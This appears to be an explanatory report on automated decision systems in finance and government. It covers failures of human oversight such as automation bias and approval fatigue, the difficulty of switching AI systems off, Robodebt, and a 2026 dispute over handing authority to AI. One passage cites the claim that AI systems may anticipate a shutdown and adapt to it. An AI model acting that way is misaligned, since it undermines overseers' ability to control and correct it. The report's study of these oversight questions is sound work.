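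Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to run the old code too. Returning to the previous version is a natural fallback when new software fails, but nobody had checked that the old version still worked. Enforcing the $2 million limit automatically would have contained the loss even if nobody understood the fault.

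### Triggers that misfired

At the start of 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a large price move. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day (BOFIT, 2016). The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again within half an hour of the opening on 7 January. The regulator suspended it that evening. A spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016).

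The two thresholds were close together. After a 5 percent fall, a further drop of about 2 percent would halt trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Economists call this a magnet effect. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility, though other researchers found no magnet effect. The US thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. On four days in March 2020, US share prices hit the first threshold but did not reach the second after trading resumed. Automatic central-bank lending might cause less of a rush to sell, because it would give investors cash instead of stopping them from selling.

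A trigger can also go off when there is no emergency. The economist Claudia Sahm designed a recession indicator to start automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm proposed that the first payments total 0.7 percent of GDP.

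The indicator had signaled all nine US recessions since 1960 by their fourth month, with one clear false alarm in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). In July 2024 it reached 0.53. Marketplace (2024) reported at the time that Sahm did not think the country was in a recession, and she confirmed in Krugman's *An Interview With Claudia Sahm* (2025) that there had not been one. If Congress had adopted her plan, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion while inflation was still above the Fed's target.

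The unemployment rate can rise without any job losses when more people start looking for work. This explains only part of the 2024 signal, because people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two thirds of the increase.

A higher threshold would have prevented the false alarm but delayed help in real recessions. Employ America points out that designers usually tune such rules to avoid false alarms, so a recession can be under way without triggering the rule. The all-or-nothing payment made the problem worse, because a reading of 0.49 would have released nothing and 0.53 the full amount. If the payment had grown with the reading, the mistake would have cost less. In January 2026, with the indicator at 0.35, Sahm warned policymakers not to rely on it too heavily because the labor market was not following its typical pattern (Pringle 2026, *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’*).

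### Whether people catch the errors

Sahm was right to disagree with her indicator, but she had designed it and knew its weaknesses. Most people who supervise an algorithm know much less about it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, and detained more people than it recommended. Explaining an algorithm's answers sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Green argues that oversight rules create a false sense of security, and that agencies should have to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

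Reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix, because they also reverse correct decisions. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 30 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones fixes 30 and spoils 45, which leaves 115 wrong. With this model, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If the model made only 10 mistakes, that ratio would have to exceed 99.

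In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some had no help, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both models equally often. Participants' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose performed, so some may have followed the advice for the money rather than through inattention.

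Other evidence is less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they made better use of information the algorithm did not have.

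In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the time available, so people may check less in a crisis, when they have little time. Requiring human approval for every action doesn't solve this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness.

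Asking for human judgment only where it adds something may work better. In a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser compare how people and machines make decisions and consider how to combine their strengths. Machines can process large datasets quickly and avoid some human biases, while people can learn from far fewer examples and use knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that 2020 was not a housing crisis. Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs* reports that the researchers oppose leaving the risk management or supervision of financial firms to AI systems alone. A loan officer would probably do more good by examining applicants unlike any in the model's data than by approving every routine case.

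The design of the advice can help too. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compared several ways of generating recommendations. The best method was based on the assumption that people would follow the algorithm only when they were unsure, and it led to better decisions than people or algorithms made alone.

### Switching the system off

Switching off a system stops new actions but does not reverse old ones. If Knight had disconnected its servers after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. An interest rate also has no neutral "off" setting. If the rate stays at 4 percent while inflation rises from 2 to 5 percent, the inflation-adjusted rate falls from 2 percent to −1 percent, so monetary policy becomes much looser without anyone deciding to loosen it.

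Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that authorities can't simply switch off an AI system that other systems need, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault. A stock market can close for an afternoon, but if a large bank's cash-management system stops releasing payments, the banks expecting those payments run short of money. Danielsson adds that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. For example, commercial banks' systems might withdraw money early if they expected the central bank to take its lending system offline during a panic.

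Such dependence tends to grow, as in the example of BoB, so Danielsson doubts promises always to keep a human in the loop.

A central bank could reduce this dependence by keeping a substitute ready. Staff could calculate a Taylor-rule interest rate every month from data they collect separately, since a fallback that uses the same faulty nowcast would fail along with the main system. They could also run the bank without the AI system for a few days on a fixed schedule. These drills would reduce accuracy somewhat in normal times, but Knight's experience shows the danger of trying a fallback for the first time in an emergency.

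### A trial without authority

The safest way to test an economic controller is to have it make recommendations without carrying them out. Before each meeting, the system could file its forecast and preferred interest rate under seal, and officials would decide without seeing them. Because the forecasts would be filed before the outcomes were known, they would be free of look-ahead bias. After a few years, the central bank would know how the forecasts compared with its staff's, how much the recommendation changed when the system received the same data twice, and how often the system would have hit its cap or broken an instruction.

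In a second stage, officials would see the recommendations, and the central bank could test the officials as well as the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, and having them regularly do the work without it. Less disagreement could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. To tell the difference, the bank could plant a few errors in the recommendations and count how many the officials catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners.

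Neither stage would show how the system's own policies affect the economy, because the economy responds only to the rate that officials set. A lender can test a model by letting it decide for a random tenth of applicants and comparing their repayments with the others'. A central bank can't run such a comparison because a country has only one policy rate.

A trial would also probably end before a crisis occurred. Danielsson estimates that financial crises occur one year in 43. At that rate, a five-year trial has an 11 percent chance of including one, and a trial would need to last nearly 30 years to have a 50 percent chance. Even a system that fails in half of all crises would have a one in eight chance of handling three in a row. Central banks could pool their results, but crises like the one in 2008 hit many countries at once, so forty countries would not provide forty independent tests.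 Simulated crises would help, but they include only the reactions their designers thought of.

Gradual introduction has the same weakness. Knight installed its new software in stages from 27 July, but the trading programme that needed it did not start until 1 August, so the early stages did not test how it would handle those orders. A central bank that relaxed a system's limits after each calm year would also give it more power over emergencies based on its record with routine decisions. The bank could instead relax the cap on ordinary rate changes as that record grew and still require human approval for emergency moves, provided that officials stayed practised enough to make them.

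## Who answers for an algorithm's economic decisions

When an official approves an interest rate that an AI system recommended, and the rate turns out to be badly wrong, it is not obvious who should answer for it. Four questions are easily confused: who chose the system's aim, who can explain the decision, who can reverse it, and who bears the loss. When a shopkeeper orders too much milk, the answer to all four is the shopkeeper. But if a bank refuses a loan because of a score it bought from another company, the answer to each may be someone different or, sometimes, nobody.

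### What a central bank owes the public

Central bankers have great power without standing for election. The usual justification is that elected politicians set the goal and the central bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will achieve it. In the United Kingdom, the government sets the 2 percent inflation target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write the finance minister an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. In the United States, Congress wrote the Fed's mandate into law, the Senate confirms its governors, and the chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

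Officials can make mistakes under these arrangements without being punished. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote several such letters as inflation passed 11 percent in 2022, and he stayed in office. Officials mostly owe the public an explanation, which they give to people who can change the law or appoint someone else.

In June 2024, Cecilia Skingsley, a former Swedish central banker and then a senior official at the Bank for International Settlements, said she could not "really see a future where an AI will be setting" interest rates, as Jones (2024) reported in *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’*. "We like to hold humans accountable," she said. The article also mentions that the models were untested and could hallucinate, meaning invent facts. Better models reduce that concern, but they don't make AI accountable, since software has no reputation or job to lose.

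Skingsley's point does not quite support her conclusion, because officials could choose the system, publish its instructions and answer for the rates it sets, much as a minister answers for thousands of decisions a department makes. Her argument is strongest against a system that no official answers for.

Supporters of an algorithmic Fed, such as Mallaby, can reply that a committee is hard to inspect too. The Fed releases full transcripts only after about five years, and nobody can rerun a meeting with different data to see how the members would have voted. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar argument about discrimination. An investigator can give an algorithm two applicants who differ in one detail and compare the results, but can't do this reliably with a human manager.

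Suppose the Taylor rule sets the rate when inflation is 3 percent, the target is 2 percent, the neutral real rate is 1 percent and statisticians put the output gap at −2 percent:

i = 1 + 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × (−2) = 3.5 percent

Inflation then climbs to 6 percent, and the statisticians revise the gap to +1 percent. With the new figure the rule gives 5 percent, so anyone can see that the bad estimate made the rate 1.5 points too low. If a committee had set the rate, investigators could not work out so precisely how much each cause contributed to the error. A large language model would be harder to investigate than the rule or a committee, even if its developer published every weight.

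| Question | Committee | Published formula | Language model from an outside developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim? | Legislators set the goals, and members weigh them privately | Whoever approved the weights, on the record | Whoever wrote the instructions, with some influence from the developer's training |
| Who can explain the rate? | The members, with help from the minutes | Anyone with the data | The model can offer reasons, but they may not be what produced the rate |
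| Who can reverse it? | The committee, at its next meeting | Officials with the power to override it | The same officials, if they can still set a rate without the model |

Borrowers, workers and savers bear the loss from a badly set interest rate, whether a person or a machine chose it, because central banks do not compensate people for bad monetary policy. A mistake is easier to explain when the rate comes from a published formula than when a committee sets it, but the formula doesn't settle who should lose their job over the mistake. If officials only sign what an AI system recommends, they may take the blame for decisions they had little ability to judge. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. An official's signature is also weak evidence that anyone judged the rate, because human reviewers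 are poor at catching errors. A law requiring officials to publish their own reasons for accepting each recommendation would at least make them do some of the thinking.

### The right to know why a lender refused

US law specifies what a lender must tell an applicant it refuses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in 2022 that this duty applies even when the lender's model is too complex to explain. It added in 2023 that if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too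 vague a reason.

With a logistic regression, a lender can take its reasons for rejecting an applicant directly from the formula. If a missed payment adds 0.8 to the applicant's risk score, a high card balance 0.6 and a short credit history 0.1, the lender lists them in that order. A more flexible model might still add 0.6 for the card balance but add 1.0 only when an applicant has both a missed payment and a short history. Removing either one would remove the whole 1.0. If the lender splits the 1.0 equally, each gets 0.5 and the card balance ranks first, but if it assigns the full 1.0 to each, the card balance ranks last. Both rankings are defensible, so two lenders using the same model could give an applicant different advice on what to fix.

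In April 2026 the CFPB finalised amendments to Regulation B that removed liability for disparate impact, where a neutrally worded rule disadvantages one group more than others. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, so applicants can learn what counted against them, but under this law they have less power to challenge a model for its effect on their group.

In Europe, the main difficulty was that the company calculating a credit score often does not make the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), considered the case of a German woman whose lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how its scoring worked, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the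 case saw that, on this argument, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal, and the lender would be unable to because it had not calculated the score.

The CJEU closed that gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court said that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits such automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, national laws and explicit consent, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). Whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. A bank could argue that its employees give real weight to other information, and a court would then have to decide whether they do.

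An Austrian case settled how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU explains that she was entitled to understand which of her data the company used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. In the earlier lending example, the lender could tell an applicant that without last year's missed payment, the estimated risk would have been 8 percent instead of 16, below the cut-off. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court,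 which decides how much the customer may see.

This standard also weakens the case for publishing a central bank's algorithm without explaining its decisions. If a formula alone is not an adequate explanation for one phone customer, the weights of a large neural network would not adequately explain a central bank's decisions to a whole country.

### Rules for the model itself

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems as well as the individual decisions made with them. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The AI Act Service Desk, run by the European Commission, confirms that these providers include a credit bureau whose scores other companies use. The high-risk category excludes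 customer-support systems that only help applicants fill in a form and systems that only monitor a bank's exposure after it has made its loans. It also excludes models that assess companies, because it covers only assessments of natural persons.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The first of those standards appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

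Private lenders' existing systems may remain exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to launch a model early and then leave it unchanged, even though credit models become less accurate with age.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out another right under the Act, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision. The 2026 amendment did not list this article among those it postponed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the right against a lender before that date. Until then, refused borrowers in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's rule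 on automated decisions that are necessary for a contract.

American bank regulators have taken a different approach, through guidance on model risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep a list of their models, including those bought from suppliers, to test them and to have independent staff challenge them. In April 2026, the regulators replaced this with more flexible guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance still covers an ordinary underwriting model, but not a language-model agent that reads applicants' bank statements for it. The bank must still manage the risks of using such an agent. The guidance makes someone at the bank responsible for each model it covers, but gives borrowers no rights.

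### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did more damage than most failures of complex AI, using a formula a schoolchild could check. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to accuse people of having received too much in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only annual totals. The system therefore assumed steady earnings:

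assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and correctly claims A$550 for 13 fortnights. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × 900 = A$100. The system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, though she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many welfare recipients move in and out of work.

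Before Robodebt, staff used averaging more sparingly and investigated discrepancies themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some people paid debts they did not owe because they could not find the documents or assumed the government must be right.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. Since the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other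 recipients could not use them. In 2018 an outside law firm told the department in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

The scheme ended only after recipients sued. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid, and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

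In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from families who linked the suicides of relatives to the debts. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in early 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which Morrison denied. It also found that officials had misled the government's ombudsman. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated government decisions, plain explanations for the people affected, and publication of the rules and algorithms.

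The government promised refunds in May 2020, then agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 for each person who had paid a debt. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials knew. An official inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The two best-known, both former department heads, had already left their posts. Recipients, and later taxpayers, therefore bore nearly all of the financial loss.

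This history counts against the idea that a simple algorithm makes people accountable. The formula was simple and several lawyers understood it, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so for four years. People needed a quick way to have their debts suspended, and officials needed to publish rulings against their own system.

The AI Act might not have covered it either. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to "reclaim" benefits. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and software that divides by 26 probably falls under that exclusion.

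### When software orders the wrong goods

A firm is generally bound by the orders its software places, even if no employee has looked at them. Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused another firm's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software to assess whether the other firm had knowingly exploited a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave on fares.

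The firm can then try to recover its loss from the software vendor, and the vendor from the developer of the underlying model. Vendors' contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $200,000 a year, the vendor pays a model developer $20,000 a year, and a faulty update to the model leaves the retailer with $5 million of unsellable stock. With such limits in both contracts, the retailer can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, or 4 percent of its loss, and the vendor can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The developer may therefore bear the smallest share of the loss, even though it is best able to prevent a faulty update.

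Finding the cause of a loss can be as hard as recovering the money. The retailer is at fault if it set the stock target too high. The vendor is at fault if its program treats every failed call to the model as an order for zero units, as happened in Amar's simulation. A developer that changes the model without notice may also be at fault. But language-model agents can place different orders in identical conditions, so the retailer may be unable to reproduce the error. It needs a record of the model version, the instructions and the data behind each order.

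In 2001, the sportswear company Nike blamed demand-planning software from i2 Technologies for about $100 million in lost sales, after it had ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. i2 replied that Nike had not followed its advice on how to install the system. Both companies' share prices fell, and the public never got a clear account of who was at fault.

New EU rules on liability for defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They provide compensation only to individuals, for injury and certain other damage, so a retailer left with too much stock can't claim under them. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, the AI Act requires suppliers to give the company responsible for the finished system the information it needs, and the 2026 amendment introduced fines for failing to do so. Ordinary stock-ordering software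 isn't on the high-risk list, so responsibility for it depends mostly on contracts, and a large retailer can negotiate better terms than a corner shop can.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, but it also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said publicly in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people should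 stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that this judgment could derive from human values.

Executives at Anthropic's rivals objected to the idea of handing society over to AI, without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

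Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the post did not address his earlier remarks.

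Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The criticism is fair, because a committee that signs every rate a system recommends is still formally in control. But his own distinction between performing a task and governing is hard to apply to economic policy. Calculating the interest rate that best meets a fixed goal is a task, while deciding how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation is governing. A rate-setting system does both unless someone else has already chosen how its loss function weighs unemployment against inflation. By the same test, the AI systems in the economy his 2024 essay describes would be involved in governing if they chose what to reward, even if they learned their values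 from people.

Neither side explained how to tell when people have lost the ability to take a decision back. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes theories in which, past some threshold, the skills, institutions and political standing needed to take a decision back may no longer exist. According to the paper, no widely accepted measure tracks how close a society is to that point. A central bank that had come to depend on its system, as in the BoB example, could cross such a threshold while keeping its legal powers.
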